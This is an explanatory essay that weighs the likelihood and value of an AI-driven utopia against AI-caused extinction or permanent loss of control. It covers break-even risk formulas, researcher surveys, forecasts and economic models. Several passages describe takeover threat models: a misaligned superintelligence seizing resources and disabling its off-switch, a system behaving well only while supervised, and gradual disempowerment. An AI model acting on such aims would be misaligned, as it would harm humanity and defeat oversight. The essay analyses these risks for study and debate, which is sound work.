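# AI utopia or AI collapse: how likely each is and how to weigh one against the other

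## What the two outcomes are and how they are compared

People who study advanced artificial intelligence (AI) disagree widely about where it will lead. Some expect that machines better than humans at nearly all mental work will end most disease and poverty within decades. Others expect the same machines to kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. Many think either could happen and so see building advanced AI as a gamble.

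In this comparison, utopia means that AI brings great and lasting gains in health, wealth and quality of life. Collapse means that AI causes an existential catastrophe, either human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The probabilities of these outcomes aren't enough to decide whether the gamble is worth taking. That also requires a value for each outcome and for the life people would have had without the gamble.

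### Utopia

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, listed concrete promises of AI in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. The essay assumes what he calls powerful AI, a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei guesses that such a system could make major discoveries in biology at least ten times as fast as people do now, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because cells and animals run at a fixed speed and one experiment often has to wait for the result of another.

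The promises are based on what scientists would achieve in a century without AI. They include prevention or treatment of nearly all natural infectious disease, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths and new cases, cures for most mental illness, and a human lifespan of about 150 years. Amodei defends the lifespan estimate by noting that life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so another doubling would continue the trend. This is weak support because the earlier gain came mostly from keeping children alive, and slowing ageing is a different problem, as Amodei acknowledges.

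He is less confident about society than about medicine. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is 20% economic growth a year, which would multiply total output about sixfold in a decade. He promises nothing about peace and democracy. He sees no strong reason why AI should favour them, and he points out that it makes propaganda and surveillance easier. The essay describes a world in which everything goes right, but he gives no probability for it. Parts of that world could also arrive separately, such as the cures without the growth, or both under a dictatorship.

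Amodei deals only briefly with what people would do all day, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) devotes a whole book, *Deep Utopia*, to it. Bostrom supposes a "solved world" in which human labour is obsolete and human nature has become malleable. He calls this condition post-instrumental, because nobody's effort serves any practical purpose. This would be a bigger problem than losing one's job to a machine, because it extends beyond work. The philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024), in a review of *Deep Utopia*, gives two of the book's examples. Tiny robots could condition a person's body overnight, making exercise unnecessary, and AI could edit knowledge straight into the brain, making study unnecessary.

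Bostrom is optimistic about such a life, with reservations. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia (with Nick Bostrom)* (2024), a podcast interview, he said that the book "isn't trying to sell utopia". The goods he lists are great pleasure, the contemplation of beauty and truth, and "artificial purpose", as in golf, where the player adopts an arbitrary goal and rules that forbid the easy way of reaching it. He also thinks that ending the miseries of the present might be reason enough on its own. A review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, *Book Review*, questions whether sport would survive once science could predict an athlete's results from genes and training. Hammerton objects that Bostrom never explains how to weigh rich experience against missing meaning, which anyone who wants to put a number on utopia needs to know. The firmest part of that number is therefore the value of what Amodei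 describes, which is fewer early deaths and less illness and poverty. A reader can value these highly and still find the solved world unappealing.

### Collapse

*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the standard definition of an existential risk: one that could cause intelligent life from Earth to die out too early, or to survive but permanently lose most of its chance of a desirable future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) applies the idea to AI and distinguishes three possible outcomes.

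The Sienickis define extinction as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. Under Bostrom's broader wording, a human species that deliberately changed itself into something else would not have gone extinct. The Sienickis stress that anyone predicting extinction must explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail. People live scattered across the planet in very different circumstances, and even a terrible war or communications failure does not reach all of them.

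In ruin without recovery, people survive but permanently lose the capacity to restore a viable civilization. Bostrom remarks that one might expect survivors to rebuild eventually even after a complete collapse, so anyone who claims the loss would be permanent has to explain what would stop them.

Permanent loss of control means that humanity loses meaningful influence over the long-run course of civilization and has no realistic way to get it back. This can happen without mass death, and people may stay healthy and rich throughout. AI systems might seize control suddenly. People might also hand over one decision after another until they could no longer take them back, a process known as gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that in one of these scenarios people never challenge the AI systems that come to run society.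 The Sienickis make the related point that delegation alone doesn't prove permanent loss of control, because people may keep the power to revoke it.

These endings differ greatly in how bad they are for the people living through them, and some definitions are broader still. Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe even if progress levels off somewhat above today's standard of living. One of his examples is a stable world government that blocks new technology. By that definition, a lasting ban on advanced AI could itself be a catastrophe, though someone who cares mainly about people alive now might find the same world acceptable. A single probability of "existential catastrophe" can therefore cover outcomes that readers would value very differently.

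### The outcomes in between

A choice between utopia and collapse also leaves out the futures that economists usually discuss. In 2025, Wynne and Derr of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas considered human extinction, an end to scarcity and more ordinary paths in *Advances in AI will boost productivity, living standards over time*. They saw little empirical evidence for either extreme and found it more reasonable to expect AI to add 0.3 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade, which would raise US income per head in 2050 by a few thousand dollars.

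*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from Anthropic's own institute, covers a wider range of outcomes than earlier work. It models three paths for the US economy to 2030. Output ends up 1.6% higher than it would be without AI in the modest case, 8.3% higher in the substantial case and 32% higher in the extreme case. In the extreme case, growth reaches 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five workers in office and professional jobs is unemployed. Korinek, Jones and colleagues assign no probabilities to these paths and leave catastrophic risk out of the model. They also note that the muted effects on employment so far are equally consistent with a modest change and with the very beginning of an extreme one. Current labour statistics therefore give little help in choosing between the two.

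Other middle outcomes include disasters that humanity recovers from and successes that turn out to be disappointing. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call a risk catastrophic when it affects roughly a tenth of the world's population but allows eventual recovery. Their historical examples include the Black Death, which killed a third of Europe's population. They also describe people who are safe and comfortable but have lost their sense of purpose, a worry similar to the one in *Deep Utopia*.

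Even a very good future may count as a middle outcome if the standard is high enough. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay in the philosopher William MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), defines a eutopia as a future with at least 90% of the value of the best feasible one, and a "mostly-great" future as one with at least 50%. MacAskill and his co-author argue that even if humanity survives, it is very unlikely to reach a eutopia unless people try hard to find out what is best and aim for it.

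### Expected value and the break-even risk

The expected value of a gamble is a single number, calculated by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and adding the results. A ticket with a 50% chance of winning $10 and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of $5.

For AI, set the value of collapse at 0. Let S be the value of the baseline, meaning what people can expect if nobody builds advanced AI, and let G be the value of utopia. If the probability of collapse is p and the only other possibility is utopia, going ahead is worth (1 − p) × G. Not going ahead is worth S. Going ahead therefore has the higher expected value when

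p < 1 − S/G

The right-hand side is the break-even risk, the probability of collapse at which the two choices are equally good. The gamble is better than the baseline only when the probability of collapse is below this value.

If the baseline is worth 1, collapse 0 and utopia 1.05, the break-even risk of collapse is 4.8%. With a 9% risk, going ahead has an expected value of 0.91 × 1.05, or about 0.96, which is less than the baseline. The gamble is a bad one even though utopia is about ten times as likely as collapse. If utopia is worth 10 instead, the break-even risk rises to 90%. Even with an 80% risk, which makes collapse four times as likely as utopia, going ahead has an expected value of 0.2 × 10 = 2, twice the baseline.

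The break-even risk is most sensitive to G when G is small. Raising G from 1 to 2 lifts the break-even risk from zero to 50%, while raising it from 10 to 100 lifts the risk only from 90% to 99%. The answer can therefore reverse depending on whether utopia is slightly or greatly better than the present, but it seldom depends on whether utopia is ten or a hundred times better.

One way to set S and G is to count something, such as income or years of life. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) uses years of life. Another is to ask about gambles directly. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a post that introduces MacAskill's essay, defines one future as twice as good as another when a 50–50 gamble between the better future and extinction in a few hundred years is as good as the lesser future for sure. This uses the break-even formula in reverse, deriving G = 2S from a risk of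 50%. The definition gives "twice as good" a clear meaning, but it can't also be used to decide which gambles to accept, because it already assumes the answer.

### Adding a worse collapse and a middle outcome

Collapse need not be worth exactly 0. A comfortable life under machines that no one can remove might be worth more than extinction. Grey and Segerie also describe suffering risks, futures that contain far more suffering than all of history, possibly among trillions of artificial minds, and many people would judge these worse than no future at all. If C is the value of collapse, the break-even risk becomes (G − S)/(G − C). With the baseline at 1, it comes to:

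| Value of collapse (C) | Break-even risk if utopia is worth 1.05 | Break-even risk if utopia is worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9.1% | 95% |
| 0 | 4.8% | 90% |
| −1 | 2.4% | 82% |
| −10 | 0.5% | 45% |
| −100 | 0.05% | 8% |

C is an average over all the forms collapse might take, so a rare but extremely bad one can dominate it. If 99 collapses in 100 were worth 0 and the hundredth −1,000, the average would be −10, and a tolerable risk of 90% would fall to 45%. Someone who values comfort alone, however, might rate a rich but powerless humanity above the baseline, and would then accept any probability of losing control.

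A middle outcome with probability m and value M adds m × M to the value of going ahead. With collapse back at 0, the break-even risk becomes

1 − S/G − m × (1 − M/G)

The gamble with an 80% risk of collapse and a utopia worth 10 is worth twice the baseline if the remaining 20% is all utopia. If 15 of those 20 percentage points are instead ordinary economic growth, worth 1.2, the gamble is worth 0.15 × 1.2 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.68, which is less than the baseline, even though the probability of collapse hasn't changed. Middle outcomes can also raise the gamble's value. If 30 of the 80 points of collapse are instead disasters from which humanity recovers, worth 0.5, they add 0.15. The effect depends on whether the middle outcome takes its probability from utopia or from collapse, and an estimate of the chance of doom alone doesn't show which.

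### What people can dispute

Each of the following can change the verdict, and people who agree on one may still disagree on the others.

- The probabilities of collapse, of utopia and of everything in between.
- The values. These include how much better utopia is than the present, and whether a loss of control amid plenty is nearly as bad as extinction or hardly bad at all.
- The baseline. Life without advanced AI is not safe either: about 170,000 people die every day, and other dangers such as engineered pandemics remain. A grimmer baseline lowers S and makes a larger risk acceptable.
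- The option of waiting. The formula compares going ahead with never going ahead. If a delay would make AI safer, going ahead now also has to beat going ahead later, which is a harder test.
- Whose lives count. Suppose that future generations add 1,000 to the value of both the baseline and utopia, and that collapse wipes them out. The baseline is then worth 1,001 and utopia 1,010, and the break-even risk drops from 90% to under 1%.
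- The attitude to risk. Expected value treats a sure 1 and a one-in-ten chance of 10 as equally good. Many people would take the sure thing, and humanity cannot repeat the gamble until the results average out.
- The right to decide. It appears nowhere in the formula. A gamble can have a high expected value and still be one that no company or government may take for billions of people who never agreed to it.

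## How likely each outcome is judged to be

Nobody can measure the probability of utopia or collapse, so the published figures are judgements by AI researchers, forecasters and prominent individuals. They range from almost zero to almost 100%, partly because people are answering different questions. One person may be estimating the chance that everyone dies within ten years, another the chance that humans ever lose control to machines. A figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which event and time span it covers and who gave it.

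### Surveys of AI researchers

Few surveys cover both the best and the worst outcome. The main series that does so began in 2016 under Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports its largest round, conducted in October 2023 with 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues.

Respondents had to suppose that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run effects on humanity, ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, with mildly good, neutral and mildly bad effects in between. The survey's example of an extremely good effect was "rapid growth in human flourishing", and its example of an extremely bad one was human extinction. The question gave no time frame.

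The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one. The mean for an extremely bad outcome was higher, at 9%, because a minority of respondents gave large figures. About 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad outcome. Counting mild outcomes along with extreme ones, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48% still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, and 59% of the pessimists gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good one.

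Experts had answered similar five-way questions before. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports answers collected from four groups in 2012 and 2013, and Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 AI researchers in 2019.

| Year of survey | Extremely good | Extremely bad | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 24% | about 20% | mean |
| 2016 | 20% | 5% | median |
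| 2019 | 20% | 2% | median |
| 2022 | 10% | 5% | median |
| 2023 | 10% | 5% | median |

The 2012–13 means aren't comparable with the later medians, and they combine groups that gave very different answers. Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI gave an extremely good outcome a 17% chance, while members of the Greek AI association gave it 31%. In Grace's survey series, the median for an extremely good outcome halved between 2016 and 2022, while the median for an extremely bad one stayed the same. However, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023.

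Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but in *FAQ* (2025), a defence of its methods, she described the results as "coming soon". The best evidence from researchers on both good and bad outcomes is still three years old, and AI has advanced a great deal since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey about policy, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions differ too much to give a trend. Wanting to slow down also doesn't show how likely someone thinks a bad outcome is, since people could want a pause over a 1% risk or a 50% risk.

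### Forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting contests). In 2026, the panel considered the dangers of AI in one round and the benefits in the next.

The round on dangers ran from 19 May to 10 June. As the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) describes in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panelists estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They did so for two possible worlds. In the slow one, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert's answers were:

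| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Panelists on both sides of the argument said that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that the death toll would ever reach a tenth of humanity, because smaller disasters would lead to protective rules first. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster a 70% chance, of a smaller AI-driven disaster before the end of 2050, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage.

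None of these events is the same as collapse. The 10% figure includes disasters from which humanity recovers and leaves out a permanent loss of control in which few people die, so it could be higher or lower than the same experts' probability of collapse.

The round on benefits, held from 16 June to 7 July, produced forecasts well short of the future Amodei described. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (2026), the median expert expects US life expectancy to rise from 79 years to 95 by 2100 if AI progress is rapid, and to 85 if it is slow. Combined deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria would fall from about 2.5 million in 2023 to 500,000 in 2050 with rapid progress, or to 1.65 million with slow progress. Amodei hopes for lifespans of 150 years and economic growth of 20% a year in poor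 countries. Even with rapid progress, the median expert expects about 6% growth there in 2050 and gives only a one-in-ten chance of 11% or more. The rapid scenario assumes machines roughly as capable as the ones in Amodei's essay, but the experts doubt that such machines would change the world as much or as soon as he hopes.

The forecasters also doubt that people would feel much better off. People around the world rate their lives at 5.44 out of 10 on average, and that figure has barely moved in over a decade. Most groups of forecasters expected 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040 however fast AI advanced, and no group's median went above 6.1. Longer lives and higher incomes might still be worth a great deal, but these forecasts give little reason to expect utopia if it is judged by how people rate their own lives.

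The panel forecast each benefit separately, so its answers don't give a probability that all of them arrive together. An earlier round, reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), came closer to an overall judgment. In April and May, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, and a somewhat positive effect falls far short of utopia. On average, the experts also gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI will matter as much as the rise of humans did. That scale measures how large a change is, not whether it is good or bad, so utopia and extinction could both receive the highest rating.

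The institute's best-known figures for extinction come from a 2022 tournament in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would make humanity extinct by 2100. Grace and colleagues list the medians as 0.38% for superforecasters, 3% for AI experts, 2% for experts on nuclear and biological risks and 4.75% for specialists in existential risk. The specialists' figure was more than twelve times the superforecasters'. In a 2023 project, worried and sceptical forecasters tried to explain this gap.

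### Estimates by named people

Several people who work on AI safety gave much higher figures in the autumn of 2026. In September Evan Hubinger, head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Hubinger wrote this after a colleague resigned over similar concerns, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). The colleague said AI companies are "gambling with our lives", as quoted by Tom's Hardware in *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026).

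Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave a higher estimate in TIME in October. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late* (2026), he put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. He gave no date, but he expects human actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome. Later that month Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a summit that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years. He added, "It depends on what we do next," according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI's 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity at One in Three* (2026).

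Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems with human feedback, has described the risk in words rather than numbers. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quoted him in September on a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". According to Forbes Australia, he spoke at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". A takeover may leave many people alive, so his warning is not directly comparable with Hubinger's or Irving's.

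*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) notes that three heads of AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk, have mentioned risks of about 10–25% in interviews while continuing to build the technology. It links Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, to a scenario with a risk below 0.01%. At the other extreme, Grey and Segerie list the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%.

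Hubinger's figure is more than double the 5% that the median researcher gave in 2023, even though it covers only extinction within the next decade. People who work closely with the newest systems may know something that most researchers don't. But they are far from a random sample. Many chose safety work because they were already worried, and experts who put the risk at 1% rarely make the news.

### Why some expect extinction and others a normal technology

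The best-known argument that extinction is nearly certain is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The book starts from the fact that engineers make a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than by writing it line by line. Nobody can tell from those numbers what the system will aim for.

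Training rewards good behaviour, but many different aims can produce the same good behaviour while a system is weak and supervised. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which favoured ancestors who sought out energy-rich food and produced a species that also enjoys calorie-free sweeteners. A machine much more capable than humans would likewise pursue aims that nobody had intended. It could have reason to kill people even if it didn't hate them, because almost any large project goes better with more energy and materials and with nobody around to switch it off.

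Yudkowsky and Soares argue that humans would lose that contest and get no second attempt. Engineers can test a safety method on weak systems, but its first real test comes with a system strong enough to defeat humans.

They conclude that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, with anything like present methods, and they want an international ban so that nobody does. A reader can find each step of the argument likely and still be far from certain of the conclusion, because five independent steps with a 90% chance each have only a 59% chance of all being true. Yudkowsky regards such multiplication as a fallacy, because people set the chance of each later step too low and overlook other routes to the same end. His warning against low estimates is fair, but it doesn't by itself justify a high one.

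The mathematician Timothy Gowers read the book in the autumn of 2026 and found it better than he had expected. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) recalls a recorded conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025. His main argument then was that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill anyone. He now counts this among the first objections that come to mind, which already have well-known replies. He writes that people who dismiss the danger on such grounds need to answer those replies. Gowers has become more concerned but is still too uncertain to defend any particular view of the risk. He nevertheless joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety because the stakes are so high.

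Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, take the opposite view in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change the world as electricity did, profoundly but over decades. A new method has large effects only after it has become a useful product and people and organisations have then changed how they work. Each stage takes time, especially where mistakes can kill people.

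Narayanan and Kapoor also separate intelligence from power. A clever system can do only what its access to money, machines and networks allows, and people decide how much access to grant. They argue against the standard story of disaster, in which someone gives a machine great power and it follows a badly chosen goal to the end. A system would first have to prove reliable in less important jobs, they say, and one that misread its instructions so badly would fail there. Companies have commercial and legal reasons to keep control, and can do so through audits, monitoring and limits on access.

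They treat catastrophic misalignment as speculative, but don't claim that the risk is zero. They prefer policies that make society more resilient, such as better defences against cyberattacks, to policies that restrict who may build AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against a sudden takeover by a system that nobody has yet trusted with anything. It is weaker if competition pushes companies and armies to hand over power before a system has proved itself, or if a system behaves well in small jobs because it is still supervised. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that kind of good behaviour, so a clean record would reassure them much less than it would Narayanan and Kapoor. The two sides also disagree about the speed of AI progress. This matters because the Forecasting Research Institute's experts give an estimate for 2100 that is five times as high in the rapid world as in the slow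 one.

Irving instead arrives at 50% because several of the most basic of these disputes remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. But an estimate based on ignorance depends on how one divides up the possible outcomes. Someone who knew nothing about the odds would give survival and extinction 50% each. If survival were split into utopia, ordinary progress and loss of control, there would be four outcomes, and the same person would give extinction 25%.

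### How reliable the numbers are

Estimates of the risk from AI depend largely on which past events are treated as comparable. Statisticians call a set of comparable cases a reference class. An insurer, for example, estimates the chance of a house fire from the records of similar houses. Nobody has records of species that built machines more capable than themselves, and people disagree about which other events are similar enough to count. Earlier technologies suggest a risk near zero, since none has ended humanity, while encounters between more and less capable species suggest a much higher one.

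Narayanan and Kapoor built on this point in a 2024 essay, *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. A forecaster can justify a probability from past cases or from a well-tested theory, as astronomers do when they calculate an asteroid's path. Neither is available for extinction by AI, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement, which deserves trust only if they have shown skill at similar predictions.

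This kind of skill is almost impossible to show for rare events. One common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If one forecaster says 1%, another says 0.01%, and the event doesn't happen, their scores are 0.0001 and 0.00000001. Both are nearly perfect, although one estimate was a hundred times the other. Forecasts of extinction can't be scored at all if it happens, because nobody would be left to score them.

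Short-term forecasts can be checked against results. METR measures the longest software tasks, in hours of a human expert's time, that an AI model can complete with 80% success. In the spring of 2026 the best result was 1.5 hours, and the median expert in a Forecasting Research Institute survey predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Experts may therefore be underestimating the pace of AI, though this result doesn't show whether they are right about where that pace leads.

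The wording of a question can change the answers enormously. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an experiment in which people estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of death by lightning, gave 1 in 15 million. The first figure is 750,000 times the second. The participants were college graduates without special knowledge, and experts' answers may depend less on wording.

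However, these estimates vary somewhat with the wording of the question. Grace and colleagues gave different groups of researchers different versions of a question about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% when the cause was any future advance in AI and 10% when it was human inability to control AI. Logically, the second outcome can't be likelier than the first, because losing control is only one of the ways in which AI could bring about such an end. The researchers also expected machines to be able to do every task by 2047 but every occupation only by 2116, which is odd because an occupation consists of tasks.

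Defending the survey's methods, Grace accepts that the answers are rough but doubts that people who answered 5% were confused and meant a tiny number. Respondents who meant one in a million could have entered 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought a lot about the subject also gave slightly higher figures, which would be surprising if reflection made people realise that the risk is tiny.

Estimates depend on who is asked as well as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before an event at Harvard University, the audience's mean estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment was 50.5%. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a mean of 16.2% on nearly the same question. The audience had chosen to attend an event about the danger, but that may not explain the whole difference, because AI also advanced during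 the more than two years between the surveys.

Grace's survey has a milder version of the problem, because only 15% of the researchers it reached took part. She replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that payment gave unworried people a reason to answer. Those who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5% as everyone else. This is good evidence that a committed minority didn't produce the result, but it also means that much of the result comes from people who had hardly considered the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) also found that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety.

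Grace concedes that nobody knows exactly what respondents had in mind. Some comments mentioned dangers other than extinction, so literal extinction may account for only a small part of the 5%. The Forecasting Research Institute has also had trouble with wording, and revised its first report on the panel, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that one question had panelists predict what other panelists would say.

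Estimates also lose details when people repeat them. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026), a critique of p(doom), objects that Hubinger's 10% sounds scientific without any data behind it. The article quotes him on the next decade but then describes his figure as the risk of destruction by 2030, which is less than half that time away.

The break-even formula uses the probability of collapse if people go ahead, which may differ from even an accurate p(doom). Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance that anyone builds superintelligence, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if they do, has a p(doom) of 30% but should enter 50% in the formula. Turner's remark that the outcome depends on what people do next suggests that his figure includes some chance of a change of course. The five-way question in Grace's survey avoids part of this problem because respondents answer it on the assumption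 that the machines will exist.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments shouldn't base policy on these probabilities, especially policy that restricts what people may do. Grace answers that guessing is unavoidable. A government that lets companies rush ahead is betting that the harms will be small compared with the benefits, whether or not it writes down a number, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated guess of one official. The survey also disproved the old claim that nobody who works in AI is worried. Grace's reply refutes anyone who treats inaction as neutral, but the guesses are still not measurements, and Narayanan and Kapoor can still favour measures that are worth taking at almost any level of risk. A long pause in AI development isn't one of these, because it has large downsides if the danger is small.

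How precise a risk estimate must be depends on the break-even risk. If utopia is worth ten times the baseline and is the only alternative to collapse, the break-even risk is 90%. Nearly all published estimates are lower than that, so their unreliability hardly matters. If utopia is worth only 1.05 times the baseline, the break-even risk is 4.8%. The superforecasters' 0.38% is far below that, Hubinger's 10% is well above it, and the median researcher's 5% is almost equal to it. The decision then depends on differences between estimates that a change in the question's wording could produce.

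### Whether either outcome is likelier

In the only direct comparison, the median AI researcher in 2023 thought an extremely good outcome twice as likely as an extremely bad one. The ratio was higher in earlier years, at four to one in 2016 and ten to one among the researchers of 2019.

It would probably shrink further under a stricter definition, because "rapid growth in human flourishing" is a lower bar than utopia, which requires great gains that last. Extinction, by contrast, is already about the strictest example of a bad outcome. Both medians are also small, and the typical researcher placed most of the probability on outcomes between the two extremes.

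Subtracting an estimate of doom from 100% doesn't give the probability of utopia. The 50% left over from Irving's estimate covers every future in which AI doesn't kill everyone, including stagnation, dictatorship and modest economic growth. To compare the two outcomes fairly, a survey would have to define utopia as precisely as extinction, for example by lifespan, income and how long the gains last, and use the same time span for both.

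Even a reliable ratio of the two probabilities isn't enough to decide whether to go ahead, because the decision also depends on how good the extremely good outcome would be. Suppose the 2023 medians are correct, with a 10% chance of an extremely good outcome and a 5% chance of an extremely bad one, and the remaining 85% leaves people as well off as the baseline. If the baseline is worth 1, the extremely bad outcome 0 and the extremely good outcome 10, going ahead is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.85 × 1, or 1.85, far more than the baseline. If the extremely good outcome is worth only 1.05, going ahead is worth about 0.96, which makes it a bad gamble at the same two-to-one odds.

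## Economic growth against the risk of extinction

Economists have tried to work out the value of utopia from income and years of life. The best-known attempt is *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones of Stanford University, which a journal published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. It considers an AI that will either make people much richer or kill them all. Jones works out how high the probability of extinction could be before growth stops being worth the risk, but he doesn't estimate that probability.

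He does this with two models. In one, people choose how many years to use a dangerous AI. In the other, they decide once whether to adopt it permanently.

### What a year of life is worth

To weigh growth against extinction, Jones needs to put a monetary value on survival. When US agencies write safety rules, they value preventing one death at about $10 million. Figures like this reflect what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

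A 40-year-old might live another 40 years, so valuing their life at $10 million puts each year at $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 of goods and services a year. A year of life is therefore worth about six years of consumption.

A year of life can be worth more than the money spent in it because of diminishing returns. The first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, while the last few thousand buy things people could easily do without. A parameter called gamma describes how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When gamma is 1 (logarithmic utility), every doubling of consumption makes life better by the same amount, without limit. When gamma is 2, every doubling halves the remaining distance to a ceiling that even infinite consumption can't exceed. When gamma is 3, people approach their ceiling faster.

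Diminishing returns also make rich people more careful with their lives, because they get less from extra money and so will give up more of it to survive. If consumption doubled, the value of a year of life would rise from 6 years of consumption to 6.7 with a gamma of 1, or to 13 with a gamma of 2.

### When to stop using a dangerous AI

In Jones's first model, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. For simplicity, all the growth and risk arrive at once, and survivors keep their new level of consumption forever.

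At today's level of consumption, a year of life is worth six years of consumption, so a 1% risk of extinction from another year of AI use is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. That year of use also adds 10% to consumption, so it is worth the risk. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption, and the loss grows. When a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, the loss is also 10%, and people should stop. In general, they should use AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. Population size and the discount rate don't affect this rule, because they change the gain and the loss in the same proportion.

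| Gamma | Years of use | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

With logarithmic utility, consumption has to grow 55-fold before the value of life reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and at a risk of 1% a year, the chance of surviving that long is about 67%. With a gamma of 2, the value of life reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57%.

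If the risk is 2% a year, growth divided by risk is only 5. A year of life is already worth 6, so people should stop at once, whatever gamma is. The answer changes at a yearly risk of about 1.7%, and no published estimate is precise enough to show whether the risk from AI is above or below that. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% for illustration.

The growth rate matters just as much. At 5% growth, even a 1% yearly risk is too high. Jones chose 10% to be generous to AI, since US growth per person has averaged 2% a year for 150 years. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) notes that automated AI research would produce explosive growth only under conditions that are hard to meet.

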